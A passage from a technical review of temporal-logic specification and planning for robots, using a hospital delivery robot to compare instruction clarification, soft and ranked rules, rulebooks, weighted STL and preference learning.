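Fang and colleagues illustrate ClarifySTL with a requirement about two signals, x₁ and x₂. Between seconds 10 and 150, if x₁ exceeds 0.2, x₂ must decrease for the next 30 seconds. The system asks by how much x₂ should decrease, and the user says 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds start, and the user says that they start the first time x₁ exceeds 0.2. Those are sensible questions. The system then produces this formula:

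F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

The formula contains two errors. It doesn't connect the 30-second window to the moment when x₁ exceeds 0.2, so the window starts at second 0. It also changes "decrease 0.5" to "below 0.5".

Two runs expose the errors. In both, x₁ first rises above 0.2 at second 100.

| What x₂ does | Clarified sentence | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.4 until second 30, then jumps to 2 and stays there | Violated, because x₂ never decreases after second 100 | Satisfied |
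| Stays at 2 until second 100, then falls steadily to 1.5 by second 130 | Satisfied, if "decrease 0.5" means a total fall of 0.5 | Violated |

The printed formula would also be odd to give a controller. The window closes at second 30, but x₁ might first exceed 0.2 much later. Unless the controller can prevent this, it has to keep x₂ below 0.5 from the start.

To connect the window to x₁, the second G has to go inside the first part of the formula. If q stands for the intended decrease, the result is:

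G[10,150](x₁ > 0.2 → G[0,30] q)

This is correct if a new window starts whenever x₁ is above 0.2. If x₁ stays above 0.2 from second 100 to second 150, q has to hold until second 180. But the user said "the first time", which requires q only until second 130. For that reading, the formula also needs a condition that x₁ has not exceeded 0.2 earlier in the period.

Adding this with an "until", as in "x₁ ≤ 0.2 until x₁ > 0.2 and the window begins", would make a formula that no signal can satisfy under Fang and colleagues' definition. Their "until" requires the left side to still hold when the right side comes true, and x₁ cannot be at most 0.2 and above 0.2 at the same moment.

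The meaning of q is also still ambiguous. "Decrease 0.5 for the next 30 seconds" could mean a total fall of 0.5 or a fall of 0.5 every second. The system prompted for a number and treated the sentence as complete once it received one.

A similar sentence elsewhere in the paper does use "below 0.5", so the printed example may mix up two requirements. Whatever the cause, the user answered both questions properly and still got the wrong formula. Clarification improves the sentence, but the translation in step 5 happens after the questions and can still fail.

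### Showing where each part came from

An older system, *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), lets the user look at the translation itself. A language model translates the sentence into an LTL formula and explains which phrase produced which part. The user can edit, add or delete these pairs of phrase and formula part, and the model then translates the sentence again with the corrected pairs in its prompt. The system also runs the model several times, shows how often the runs agreed on each pair and offers the alternatives in a menu.

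One sentence in the nl2spec tests was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps". nl2spec translated the second half as X X b, which means that b holds exactly two steps later. The writer meant that b holds at the same step as a or at the next one. Replacing X X b with b ∨ X b gave the intended formula, G(a → (b ∨ X b)). Other readers might expect b to hold at both of the next two steps, so the sentence has at least three plausible meanings.

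To test nl2spec, five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected to be difficult, and at least nine turned out to be ambiguous. With Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022, the system translated 16 correctly at the first attempt and 31 after up to three rounds of editing. One of the remaining five, "Once a happened, b won't happen again", had to be translated by hand. Current models would do better on the first attempt, but somebody would still need to say which reading of each ambiguous sentence was intended.

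One of Cosler and colleagues' examples of ambiguity has two readings that are equivalent by the usual definition of "until". The sentence "a holds until b holds or always a holds" could mean (a U b) ∨ G a or a U (b ∨ G a), and they describe how a user can add brackets to get the first. If a always holds, both formulas are true. If it doesn't, both require a to hold until b does. A program that checked for equivalence first, as Fushimi and colleagues' does with its merging rules, could have spared the user the correction.

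Users of nl2spec must be able to read pieces of temporal logic, which most nurses can't do. The pairs can also look right when the whole formula is wrong. For the nurse's order, a similar system for STL might pair "keep out of the theatre corridor" with ¬c, which would look right. But it is unclear how long ¬c must hold, and that depends on how ¬c combines with the rest of the formula.

*Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models* (Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel, 2024) addresses this weakness with SYNTHTL, a later system for computer chips. SYNTHTL arranges the pieces in a tree, where each branch shows how a phrase splits into smaller phrases and how their formulas combine. A program then assembles the final formula from the tree. The user checks each split as well as each piece.

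The tree also keeps long specifications manageable. If ten clauses have two readings each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible formulas, but the user only has to check 20 short readings. In one of Mendoza and colleagues' cases, the options combined into about 70 million billion candidate formulas, but a person checked 96 small translations and corrected 18 formulas and 11 splits.

Part of this method doesn't carry over from chips to robots. A chip designer already has a design, so a program can discard any reading of a sentence that the design violates. A robot's planner can't discard readings this way, because it hasn't yet produced the behaviour to check them against.

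### When is a question worth asking?

ClarifySTL took an average of 3.7 rounds of clarification per requirement on DeepSTL. That is reasonable for a safety rule that a hospital will use for years, but probably too slow for a nurse who wants medicine delivered within five minutes.

Badly worded questions make this worse. When Fang and colleagues replaced ClarifySTL's vagueness questions with ones from an ordinary prompt, the average rose to 6.5 rounds and the formulas became less accurate. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) describe a possible cause in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*. People give wrong or uncertain answers to hard questions, so the robot has to ask again. Their robot, which picks out one object among several similar ones, chooses questions based on how easily a person could answer them as well as how many objects the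 answer would rule out.

One way to decide whether to ask is to put a cost on each mistake. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, assigns a cost of 5 to acting on an ambiguous instruction and a cost of 1 to asking about a clear one. Let p be the probability that the instruction is clear, and suppose that it is otherwise ambiguous. Acting then has an expected cost of 5(1 − p), and asking has an expected cost of p. Acting is cheaper when:

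5(1 − p) < p, or p > 5/6

The robot should act only if it is more than about 83 percent sure that the instruction is clear. If the instruction might be unsafe rather than ambiguous, Derner sets the penalty for acting at 20 and the penalty for asking at 2, which raises the threshold to 18/19, or about 95 percent.

In tests on household instructions with three small language models, this rule had an average cost of 0.28 per instruction. The alternatives, which included telling the model the costs and letting it decide, had costs between 0.57 and 0.83. In two new settings, the rule's cost was clearly lower in only half of the comparisons, but never clearly higher.

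The rule needs a reliable probability, which is hard to get. Derner asks the model about each instruction ten times, but the ten answers are often unanimous, so he combines them with separate scores for ambiguity and risk. The parser's scores would be a poor substitute, because a robot that treated the parser's 99 percent as the probability that the instruction means "avoid A only on the second leg" would drive through the operating theatre on the first leg without asking.

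Other measures of a good question leave out how serious the mistakes are. *PACT* (2026) divides the share of steps on which the robot helps correctly by one plus the average number of questions per step. A robot that never asks and is right on 70 percent of steps scores 0.70, while one that asks at every second step and is right on 95 percent scores 0.95/1.5, or about 0.63. The robot that never asks scores higher whether its mistakes involve bringing the wrong cup or blocking the way out of surgery.

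For the nurse's order, the robot should first check whether one plan satisfies both readings. If waiting in room 4 causes little disruption, it can wait. If another patient needs the robot and the corridor is the only way out, it should ask, "May I use the theatre corridor once I've delivered the medicine?" The nurse can answer yes or no without knowing any formal logic.

These methods don't help when a sentence is clear but doesn't say what the speaker wants. Suppose a nurse tells the robot, "Take the medicine to room 4," unaware that the patient moved to room 6 this morning. The instruction is neither vague nor ambiguous, so the parser finds one reading, ClarifySTL has nothing to clarify, and nl2spec correctly pairs "room 4" with room_4. The robot meets the deadline and stays out of the corridor, but it delivers the medicine to the wrong room.

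## How does a planner follow rules that it may break?

Sometimes an order is clear and says what the nurse wants, but the robot cannot carry out all of it. Suppose the medicine must arrive within 300 seconds, the theatre corridor is off limits, and someone has decided that "close to people" means within 1.5 metres. The robot has three routes to room 4:

- **Route A** arrives at second 240 and passes within 0.6 metres of a person.
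- **Route B** arrives at second 330 and stays 2.0 metres away from everyone.
- **Route C** arrives at second 200 but goes through the theatre corridor.

Each route breaks a rule. If all three rules are hard constraints, the planner returns no plan and the robot does not deliver the medicine. If the deadline and the corridor ban are hard and the distance rule is soft, only route A is allowed. The robot would take it even if it passed 0.1 metres from the person, because a soft rule cannot exclude the only remaining plan.

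The planner can consider route B only if the deadline becomes soft too. A hard rule needs only a yes-or-no test, but soft rules need a measure of how badly a plan breaks each one and a way to compare breaches of different rules. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) calls the resulting problem minimum-violation synthesis. Each rule has a penalty, and the planner tries to keep the penalties as small as possible.

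The obvious measures here are seconds late and metres too close. Suppose the penalty is one point for each second and w points for each metre. Route A is 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 metres too close, so its penalty is 0.9w. Route B is 30 seconds late, so its penalty is 30. The two penalties are equal when w = 30/0.9, or about 33.

The alternative is to rank the rules. The planner first minimises breaches of the top rule and considers the next rule only to break ties. It never has to convert metres into seconds, so it doesn't need w.

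| Deadline | Distance from people | Corridor ban | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Hard | Hard | None |
| Hard | Soft | Hard | A |
| Soft, 1 point per second | Soft, w below 33 | Hard | A |
| Soft, 1 point per second | Soft, w above 33 | Hard | B |
| Soft, ranked first | Soft, ranked second | Hard | A |
| Soft, ranked second | Soft, ranked first | Hard | B |

If the corridor ban were soft, the planner could consider route C again. If route C passes nobody closely, its only cost is the penalty for entering the corridor. With w at 50, route A has a cost of 45 and route B a cost of 30, so the robot would take route C past the operating theatre if the penalty were below 30.

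### Counting broken rules

The simplest way to measure violations is to record only whether each rule was broken. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) give each LTL formula a reward, which a plan earns only by satisfying that formula. The planner looks for the plan with the largest total reward.

A planner could find the best plan by trying every subset of the formulas, but ten formulas have 1,024 subsets. Tůmová and colleagues instead build one automaton that tracks all the formulas, with their rewards on its transitions. A single search of that automaton provably finds the best plan. The automaton's size can still grow exponentially with the combined length of the formulas.

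The rewards can also encode a strict ranking. With n formulas in order of importance, formula i gets a reward of 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ. Three formulas are then worth 4, 2 and 1 points, so the first is worth more than the other two together.

No formula is compulsory in this scheme. Rahmani and O'Kane (2020), in *What to Do When You Can't Do It All*, add a hard LTL mission that every plan must satisfy, followed by a ranked list of soft formulas. Their example is a robot that entertains the residents of a retirement home by juggling and making balloon animals. Its mission is to keep visiting both common rooms. The soft rules might include these:

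- If the robot makes balloon animals in room 1, it should also make them in room 2.
- If it is making balloon animals in room 2, it should eventually juggle there as well.
- It should never make balloon animals in room 2, because the residents there dislike them.

Once the robot has made balloon animals in room 1, it cannot obey both the first rule and the last, so the ranking determines which one it breaks. With n soft formulas, breaking formula i adds a penalty of nⁿ⁻ⁱ, so the penalties for three formulas are 9, 3 and 1. Tůmová and colleagues use different numbers, but the effect is the same because breaking a rule always adds a larger penalty than breaking all the rules below it. Many plans may share the lowest total penalty. Rahmani and O'Kane prove that finding the shortest of these plans is computationally hard, even approximately, so their planner looks for a reasonably short one instead.

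For the hospital robot, the hard mission would be to reach room 4 eventually and stay out of the corridor. The deadline and the distance rule would be soft. This is enough to choose between routes A and B, but the scoring ignores how badly a soft rule is broken. A robot that is going to be one second late loses the deadline's full value, so it gains nothing by hurrying. If the most room it can give someone is 1.4 metres, passing at 0.1 metres scores the same.

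### Measuring how badly a rule is broken

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, illustrate the same problem with a 45 km/h speed limit. A score of 0 for staying below the limit and 1 for exceeding it at any point is little help once the car has to speed. They suggest measuring how long the car was above the limit, or multiplying that time by how far its top speed exceeded the limit. For collisions with people, they propose measuring the kinetic energy transferred to them, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes as hard as possible.

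STL already has a measure of this kind in robustness, which is negative when a trajectory violates a formula. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, use the size of the negative part as the violation. For a formula φ and a trajectory y:

violation = −min(0, robustness of φ on y)

Route A has a robustness of 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9 on the distance rule, so its violation is 0.9. A trajectory that satisfies the rule has a violation of 0, no matter how large its margin is.

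Robustness reflects only the worst moment, so different manoeuvres can get the same score. In an example from Halder and colleagues, a car overtakes a broken-down vehicle. Two trajectories leave the lane by the same distance and score the same, although only one returns to it. Measuring only time doesn't work either. In a simulated intersection, a planner that did so drove off the road and never got back into its lane.

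One solution is to score a car outside its lane by adding how far out it is to how long it stays out, with a weight that sets how much the time counts. A small weight makes the planner keep close to the lane, and a large one makes it return quickly. So even a single rule can require someone to choose how to weigh time against distance.

The measure also has to keep increasing as the violation gets worse. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, measures how much of the car's area is off the road. That number stops growing once the whole car is off the road, so a car in the ditch would score the same as one in the middle of a field. The benchmark therefore adds the square of the car's distance from the road.

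### Putting weights inside the formula

*Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) attaches positive weights to the parts of an STL formula. The weights change a trajectory's robustness score but not whether the trajectory satisfies the formula, because the definition only allows scores to be combined in ways that keep the sign of ordinary robustness. Route A therefore breaks the distance rule whatever weight that rule has.

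For parts joined by "and", one version of the score works like this:

1. Divide each weight by the total, so that the weights add up to 1. Call the result p.
2. Multiply the score of each violated part by its p.
3. Multiply the score of each satisfied part by 1 − p.
4. Take the smallest result.

In one of their examples, a signal must stay at or above 1 during one period (weight 4) and at or below 3 during another (weight 2), so the values of p are 2/3 and 1/3. A signal that satisfies both parts by 0.25 scores min(1/3 × 0.25, 2/3 × 0.25), or about 0.083. A signal that violates both by 0.25 scores min(2/3 × −0.25, 1/3 × −0.25), or about −0.167. In both cases, the more important part determines the score.

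The nurse's rules fit this scheme if the deadline is written as a condition on the arrival time, 300 − arrival > 0. If the deadline has a weight of 1 and the distance rule has a weight of w, route A scores −0.9w/(w + 1) and route B scores −30/(w + 1). The planner picks the route with the higher score, so it again switches from A to B when w reaches about 33.

The two methods agree here because each route breaks only one of these rules. With w at 20, a fourth route that was 30 seconds late and also passed within 0.6 metres of someone would have a total penalty of 48 points, compared with 30 for route B. Both routes would have the same weighted STL score, about −1.43, because the score is a minimum and depends only on the worse breach. Mehdipour and colleagues also define a weighted score that averages over the parts, which reduces this problem.

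Weights on temporal operators can express preferences about time. Ordinary robustness gives the same score to a delivery in the first minute and one in the fifth if the robot gets equally far into the room. Larger weights on the earlier moments of F[0,300] d can express "within five minutes, and the sooner the better".

### Leaving some rules unranked

Ranking every rule can force decisions nobody is ready to make. The hospital may be sure that the corridor ban matters most but have no view on whether lateness is worse than passing close to people. Censi and colleagues designed rulebooks for this situation. A rulebook is a set of rules, each with a measure of violation, and a priority order that may leave some pairs of rules unranked. At the time, they were using rulebooks at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, to specify how its cars should behave.

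The order on the rules determines an order on the outcomes. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, x breaks some higher-ranked rule less than y does.

In one possible ranking, the corridor ban is above the deadline and the distance rule, with no order between those two. Route A may be worse than route C on distance, but it is better on the higher-ranked corridor ban, so it is at least as good as C overall. The reverse does not hold, because no rule ranks above the ban that C breaks. Route A is therefore better than C, and the same reasoning shows that route B is too.

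The rulebook doesn't rank A against B. A does worse on distance, B does worse on the deadline, and neither makes up for it by doing better on a higher-priority rule, so a planner may choose either. Censi and colleagues consider this freedom an advantage, because the people who write the rules don't have to settle details they don't care about. If they do care, they can add the missing priority later without reversing any preference the rulebook already expresses.

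They can also give two rules the same rank. This alone doesn't settle the choice between A and B either, but it lets the designer merge the two rules into a weighted sum, and then w determines the choice. A rulebook can therefore contain both ranks and weights. The designer can also split one rule into two. In another example, a car must either hit an object in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. With a single collision rule, the car would compare the severity of the two crashes. It stays in its lane if the rule is split so that avoiding collisions that are its own fault ranks above avoiding collisions that others cause.

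Even the top rule in a rulebook is not a hard constraint. If routes A and B were both blocked, a planner with a hard corridor ban would return no plan, but one with a rulebook would send the robot through the corridor. Censi and colleagues deliberately leave out the notion of an impossible task because a car about to crash has to do something, and they want it to "choose the least catastrophic option".

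A planner that has to pick one plan usually needs a complete ranking. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) relies on an earlier result that any rulebook can be extended to a complete ranking, and that the best plan under the extended ranking is also among the best under the original. The extension may be arbitrary, though. If a programmer puts the deadline before the distance rule, the robot will always take route A, even though the hospital never expressed that preference.

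### Ranking every rule

Strict ranking has a weakness when violations are measured on a continuous scale, because a tiny difference on a higher rule overrides any difference on a lower one. For example, a trajectory with violations of 3.005 on the top rule and 100 on the second would beat one with violations of 3.006 and 2. Real measurements are almost never exactly equal, so the lower rules would rarely affect the choice unless several plans satisfied the top rule completely.

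It might seem enough to treat small differences as ties, but this can make the preferences circular. Suppose the deadline ranks first and the planner ignores differences of less than 10 seconds:

| Route | Seconds late | Metres too close |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.1 |

Route 2 beats route 1, because they tie on lateness and route 2 keeps further away. Route 3 beats route 2 for the same reason. But route 1 beats route 3, because 16 seconds is too much to ignore. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) notes that a rulebook cannot produce a circular ranking like this, because every rule assigns each outcome a fixed number.

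Halder and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing each rule's violations into fixed intervals and having the planner compare only the interval numbers. Level 0 means no violation. With intervals of 10 seconds, level 1 covers delays of up to 10 seconds and level 2 covers longer delays of up to 20. The three routes are then at levels 0, 1 and 2 for lateness, so the planner chooses route 1 and the preferences don't form a circle. Two routes that were 3 and 8 seconds late would tie, and the distance rule would decide between them. The oversensitivity remains only at the boundaries between intervals, where delays of 9 and 11 seconds still get different levels.

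With a limited number of intervals, the ranking can also become a single number. In the overtaking example, avoiding collisions ranks first, making progress second and staying in lane third. Their violations can reach levels 1, 6 and 3, which need one, three and two binary digits. The program writes the digits side by side, which gives:

total = 32 × collision level + 4 × progress level + lane level

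A trajectory with levels 0, 1 and 1 scores 5, and one that collides, with levels 1, 4 and 0, scores 48. The worst possible trajectory without a collision scores 4 × 6 + 3 = 27, so no combination of lower breaches can outweigh a collision. Strict ranking is therefore equivalent to a weighted sum with very large gaps between the weights, as long as each violation has a limited number of levels. If violations are measured on a continuous scale, generally no weights can reproduce the ranking.

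Halder and colleagues tested the method with 12 rules on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. Respecting the vehicle's physical limits and avoiding collisions rank highest, making way for ambulances ranks lower, and keeping to a schedule is at the bottom. The first two rules have only one level of violation, so a minor collision counts the same as a fatal crash. The other ten have 31 levels each. The score needs 52 binary digits, and the top rule has a weight of 2⁵¹, or about two million billion.

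They compared this with the usual stepwise method, which first minimises violations of the top rule, then holds that result fixed while minimising violations of the next rule, and so on.

| | Single score | Stepwise method |
|---|---|---|
| Average planning time | 0.38 s | 4.9 s |
| Scenarios in which it found no plan | None reported | 51.3% |

Where both methods found a plan, the plans were almost equally good. The failures may be due more to this implementation than to stepwise planning in general. The planner samples many trajectories, and at each step it had to discard those that didn't match the earlier results. Even 0.38 seconds is too slow for the test, in which the car replans every 0.2 seconds.

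A speaker can also choose the levels. *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Rahmani and Fu, 2023) adds an operator that means "this if possible, otherwise that" and a ranked form of "and". The nurse could ask for delivery within 300 seconds, otherwise within 360. She could add, as a lower priority, a distance of 1.5 metres, otherwise 0.5. This gives four acceptable combinations, ranked from 1 (best) to 4. A run's dissatisfaction score is its rank divided by 5, or 1 if it satisfies none of them. Route A has rank 2 and scores 0.4, while Route B has rank 3 and scores 0.6.

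Li and colleagues plan for uncertain surroundings by minimising the average score. A plan with an even chance of a perfect run (0.2) and a complete failure (1) averages 0.6, the same score as a plan that is certain to be 30 seconds late, so the planner would rank the two equally. When outcomes are uncertain, the ranks act as weights, even if the speaker only meant to put the options in order.

### One large breach or many small ones?

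This question can arise within a single rule. Suppose a robot should stay 1.5 metres from people, and it can either pass ten people at 1.4 metres each or pass one person at 0.6 metres. A planner that minimises the worst breach takes the first route, where the worst breach is 0.1 metres rather than 0.9. A planner that minimises the total breach takes the second, where the total is 0.9 metres rather than 1.0.

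Chang and colleagues use the worst breach by default when they measure a car's distance from other vehicles, but they also offer the total and note that the choice can change which trajectory ranks best. The right measure depends on what the rule is for. If the hospital wants to prevent the robot from knocking people over, ten passes at 1.4 metres are fairly harmless, so the worst breach is the better measure. If the robot carries infectious material, each exposure adds to the risk, so the total makes more sense.

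The argument for ranking different rules is that some rules should not be broken for any gain on less important ones. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of ranking collision avoidance above the correct use of turn signals. Few people would want a robot to crash in order to avoid a long list of missed signals. But a weighted sum allows such trades. If a collision adds 10,000 penalty points and each second of delay adds one, the robot will choose a collision over a three-hour delay. Raising the collision penalty only increases the delay at which the robot makes that choice.

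Halder and colleagues add that good weights vary from one situation to another, are easily misinterpreted, and depend on the units of each measure. A weighted sum also never selects some compromises. Suppose a route D arrives 20 seconds late and passes someone at 1.0 metre, which is 0.5 metres too close. Its weighted sum is 0.5w + 20. D beats route A only if w is above 50 and route B only if w is below 20, so no value of w selects it, even though it is less late than B and keeps further away than A.

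Strict ranking would never choose route D either, since one of the other two always does better on the top rule. A user who might want D needs to see all the options. In *Optimal Cost-Preference Trade-off Planning with Multiple Temporal Tasks*, Amorese and Lahijanian (2023) compute every plan that no other plan beats on both total cost and a user-defined preference function, and let the user choose from the list. For a hospital robot, the list could contain routes A, B and D. Choosing from a list would suit a daily delivery better than an urgent one.

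The case for weights is that the size of a breach usually matters. A robot that ranks the distance rule above the deadline will wait an hour to avoid passing someone at 1.49 metres, and one that ranks the deadline first will brush past a patient to avoid being a second late. With a w of 50, the robot would act much more like a human porter, waiting up to 45 seconds to avoid the close pass on route A but only half a second to avoid being one centimetre too close.

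The same applies to cars. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that drove into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which they interpret as putting the passengers' comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. Whether that was reasonable surely depends on the puddle's depth and the distance to the nearest oncoming car, and a fixed ranking of the two rules accounts for neither.

Wongpiromsarn keeps the ranking but gives each rule an acceptable level of risk. Plans below that level count as equally good on that rule, and the lower-ranked rules decide between them. If the hospital accepts passes that are up to 0.2 metres too close, the robot no longer waits an hour to avoid passing one centimetre too close, but it would still wait an hour to avoid passing at 1.29 metres.

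A robot can't know in advance how close it will come to moving people, so the method also gives each rule its own measure of risk, such as the average breach, the worst possible breach, or the average breach in the worst few percent of outcomes. A hospital might use the average for lateness and one of the stricter measures for collisions.

Ranking seems right for harms that nobody would trade for convenience, and weights for things that people trade off all the time. A rulebook would let the hospital rank collision avoidance and the corridor ban at the top, with a weighted sum of lateness and distance below them.

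### What remains of the guarantee?

With hard rules, the nurse learns either that the robot will obey all of them, if its model is correct, or that the order is impossible. With soft rules, the nurse learns neither, because the planner returns a plan whenever one satisfies the hard rules, and that plan may break any of the soft ones. A nurse who sees the robot set off will probably assume the medicine will arrive on time.

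The planner can still prove that no other plan breaks the soft rules less, but the strength of this proof varies between methods. The search by Tůmová and colleagues always finds a best plan for its model. Wongpiromsarn's method can stop at any time and return its best plan so far, along with a limit, for each rule, on how far that plan is from the best. If the limit on lateness is five seconds, further search can reduce the lateness by at most five seconds. Calculating these limits requires knowing how quickly the risk can change between similar plans.

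The sampling planner that Halder and colleagues use is not guaranteed to find the best plan in any limited time. On 10,000 small test problems with known solutions, its plans scored on average only 0.26 percent worse than the best possible. But the highest-ranked rules make up nearly all of that score, so a plan could do badly on the lowest-ranked rules and still score very close to the best.

None of these proofs limits how bad the best plan may be. Halder and colleagues therefore treat breaking the rules as a last resort. The car first looks for a plan that satisfies everything and may then try to repair one that doesn't. It looks for the least bad plan only if both attempts fail. A remote safety operator or an automated checker should approve that plan. If it is rejected, the car performs an emergency manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

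A hospital could more simply give each soft rule a hard limit. The robot would try to stay 1.5 metres from people but never come within 0.5 metres, and try to arrive within 300 seconds but never take more than 600. Routes A and B both remain possible, and the planner can again prove that a route stays within each limit. If no route does, it returns no plan, and the nurse knows to send someone else.

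## Where do the thresholds, weights and priorities come from?

The hospital robot could choose between its routes only because someone had decided that "close" means within 1.5 metres and that each metre too close counts as much as w seconds of delay. The nurse's instruction, "Try not to pass close to people", includes neither number, and both affect the choice. With a limit of 1.5 metres, the robot switches from route A to route B when w reaches about 33. With a limit of 1 metre, route A is only 0.4 metres too close, so the robot switches when w reaches 75. With a limit of half a metre, route A doesn't break the distance rule.

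Whoever supplies these numbers is therefore writing part of the specification. The robot could ask the nurse, but she may know what "close" means in a corridor without being able to express it in metres, and she has probably never thought about w.

### Numbers that experts choose

In most systems, an engineer chooses these values. Mehdipour and colleagues, who put weights inside STL formulas, assume that the designer already knows them. In one of their examples, a car has seven time steps to reach a green area and can get there only by driving through a blocked part of the road or by leaving its lane. The weights on the two rules determine which rule it breaks, and nothing in the task itself indicates which violation is worse.

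An engineer can make the choice less arbitrary by asking concrete questions. If a ward manager would accept a 50-second delay so that the robot passes someone at 1.5 metres instead of half a metre, w is 50. Other people would probably give different answers, which is one reason to ask a panel. Even carefully chosen numbers may need correcting after testing, as did the ban on calling for help in Calinescu and colleagues' care robot.

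### Turning vague words into degrees

Fuzzy logic lets a statement be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Assadi and Inverardi apply it to the curtain rule, under which the robot opens the curtains for an undressed user only if the user is highly distressed.

To decide whether someone is dressed, the robot adds up scores for their clothes and compares the total with a threshold. The user chooses both the scores and the threshold. In one set of scores, a dress counts 1, a nightgown or robe 0.8, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a top 0.4, and socks or a hat 0.1, with a threshold of 0.8. Only the highest score in each category counts, so a second pair of socks adds nothing. Someone in a top and trousers scores 0.9 and counts as dressed, while someone in only a robe scores 0.8 and just passes. In Assadi and Inverardi's own example, which uses slightly different scores, a user in one sock and a hat scores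 0.12 + 0.11 = 0.23 and counts as undressed.

(Their pseudocode differs from their formula, because it adds each distinct score only once. A user who gave tops and trousers 0.5 each would count as undressed while wearing both.)

Distress takes more work:

1. The robot converts each measurement into degrees. For a 40-year-old, a pulse between 90 and 153 is medium and one above 180 is high. In between, it is partly both. If the degrees change in a straight line, a pulse of 165 is medium to degree 0.56 and high to degree 0.44.
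2. A table of rules gives low, medium or high distress for each combination of age group, blood pressure, pulse and temperature. Each rule counts only as much as its worst-fitting condition.
3. The robot averages the results, with low distress worth 0.2, medium 0.5 and high 0.8.
4. If the average is above 0.6, the user is "highly distressed".

Suppose that age, blood pressure and temperature each fit one category completely, and that the rules give medium distress for a medium pulse and high distress for a high one. At a pulse of 165, the score is 0.56 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 0.8 = 0.63, so the robot opens the curtains while the user is undressed. At 160, the score is 0.58, so the robot keeps them closed.

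Assadi and Inverardi's example scores 0.635, though they omit the arithmetic. They justify the threshold of 0.6 by saying that "high" dominates above it. But the midpoint between medium (0.5) and high (0.8) is 0.65, and if only medium and high rules apply, a score of 0.635 means that the medium rules carry 55 percent of the weight. A threshold of 0.65 would be at least as easy to defend, and it would keep this user's curtains closed.

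The curtains can only be open or closed, so the degrees must still be converted into a yes-or-no decision. Fuzzy logic replaces the hard question of how distressed "highly distressed" is with many smaller ones about the garment scores, the pulse ranges, the output for each of 81 combinations of measurements, and two thresholds. Some of these are easier to answer. For example, a user can say whether a robe counts as dressed. It is harder to say whether vital signs measure distress at all, since someone who has just exercised may have a pulse of 165 and feel fine.

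### Fitting the weights to people's choices

People who cannot give a number can often say which of two runs they prefer. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) uses such preferences to find the weights in a weighted STL formula.

They simulated a car in two situations. In one, it had to come to a full stop before a stop sign. In the other, it had to stay behind a crossing until a pedestrian had gone, and keep below a speed limit. They wrote each rule as an STL formula. For each situation, they generated 100 trajectories that obeyed the rule, arranged them in 50 pairs and asked eight people which trajectory in each pair they preferred. A program then tried 1,000 random sets of weights to find the one that most often gave the preferred trajectory the higher score. It used 35 pairs per person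 for this and kept 15 for testing, and repeated the process with ten different splits.

The table shows the percentage of test pairs in which each method predicted the preferred trajectory. The other two methods are standard statistical models that do not treat the traffic rule as binding.

| Method | Stop sign | Pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted STL | 77.0 | 91.4 |
| Support vector machine | 76.7 | 88.7 |
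| Bradley-Terry model | 75.7 | 88.4 |

The predictions are much better than guessing, but the formula adds little accuracy. It helps more when one of the two trajectories breaks the rule. Using one participant's answers about the stop sign, Karagulle and colleagues paired lawful trajectories with unlawful ones. The support vector machine ranked the lawful one higher in 31 percent of pairs, and the Bradley-Terry model did so in 40 percent. After training on examples of unlawful driving, these two models reached 100 and 87 percent. Weighted STL scored 100 percent both times, which was guaranteed because positive weights never turn a violation into a satisfaction.

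This guarantee suits a stop sign, where some drivers would prefer an illegal rolling stop, but is less suitable for "try not to". Suppose the formula requires delivery within 300 seconds and a distance of at least 1.5 metres from people. A run that takes 299 seconds and passes someone at 1.51 metres satisfies both conditions, while a run that takes 60 seconds and passes at 1.49 metres violates the distance condition. Most nurses would prefer the second run, but no choice of weights can rank it above the first.

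Nor can weights always express a preference among runs that obey every rule. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, give an example with two conditions, where a run's score is the smaller of its two weighted margins:

| Run | Margin on the first condition | Margin on the second condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
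| 3 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 8 |

The weights can produce only six of the 24 possible rankings of the four runs. No choice of weights ranks both lopsided runs, 1 and 4, above the balanced ones. The paper counts seven rankings, but two of those it lists would need the first weight to be both larger and smaller than the second, and it omits one that works. Writing the same formula twice, joined by "or", makes all 24 rankings possible, although the new formula is logically equivalent to the old one. An expert can therefore limit, without noticing, which preferences a user can express.

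People's choices may also be unreliable. For the stop sign, participants answered every question twice, and all the methods predicted less well for people who contradicted themselves more. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) later fitted weights with an exact solver instead of random sampling. With only five pairs, reversing one answer visibly changed the robot's path. The paper rightly presents this as responsiveness, but one careless answer would have the same effect. More pairs would help, though the 2023 study found that even 50 could overwhelm people.

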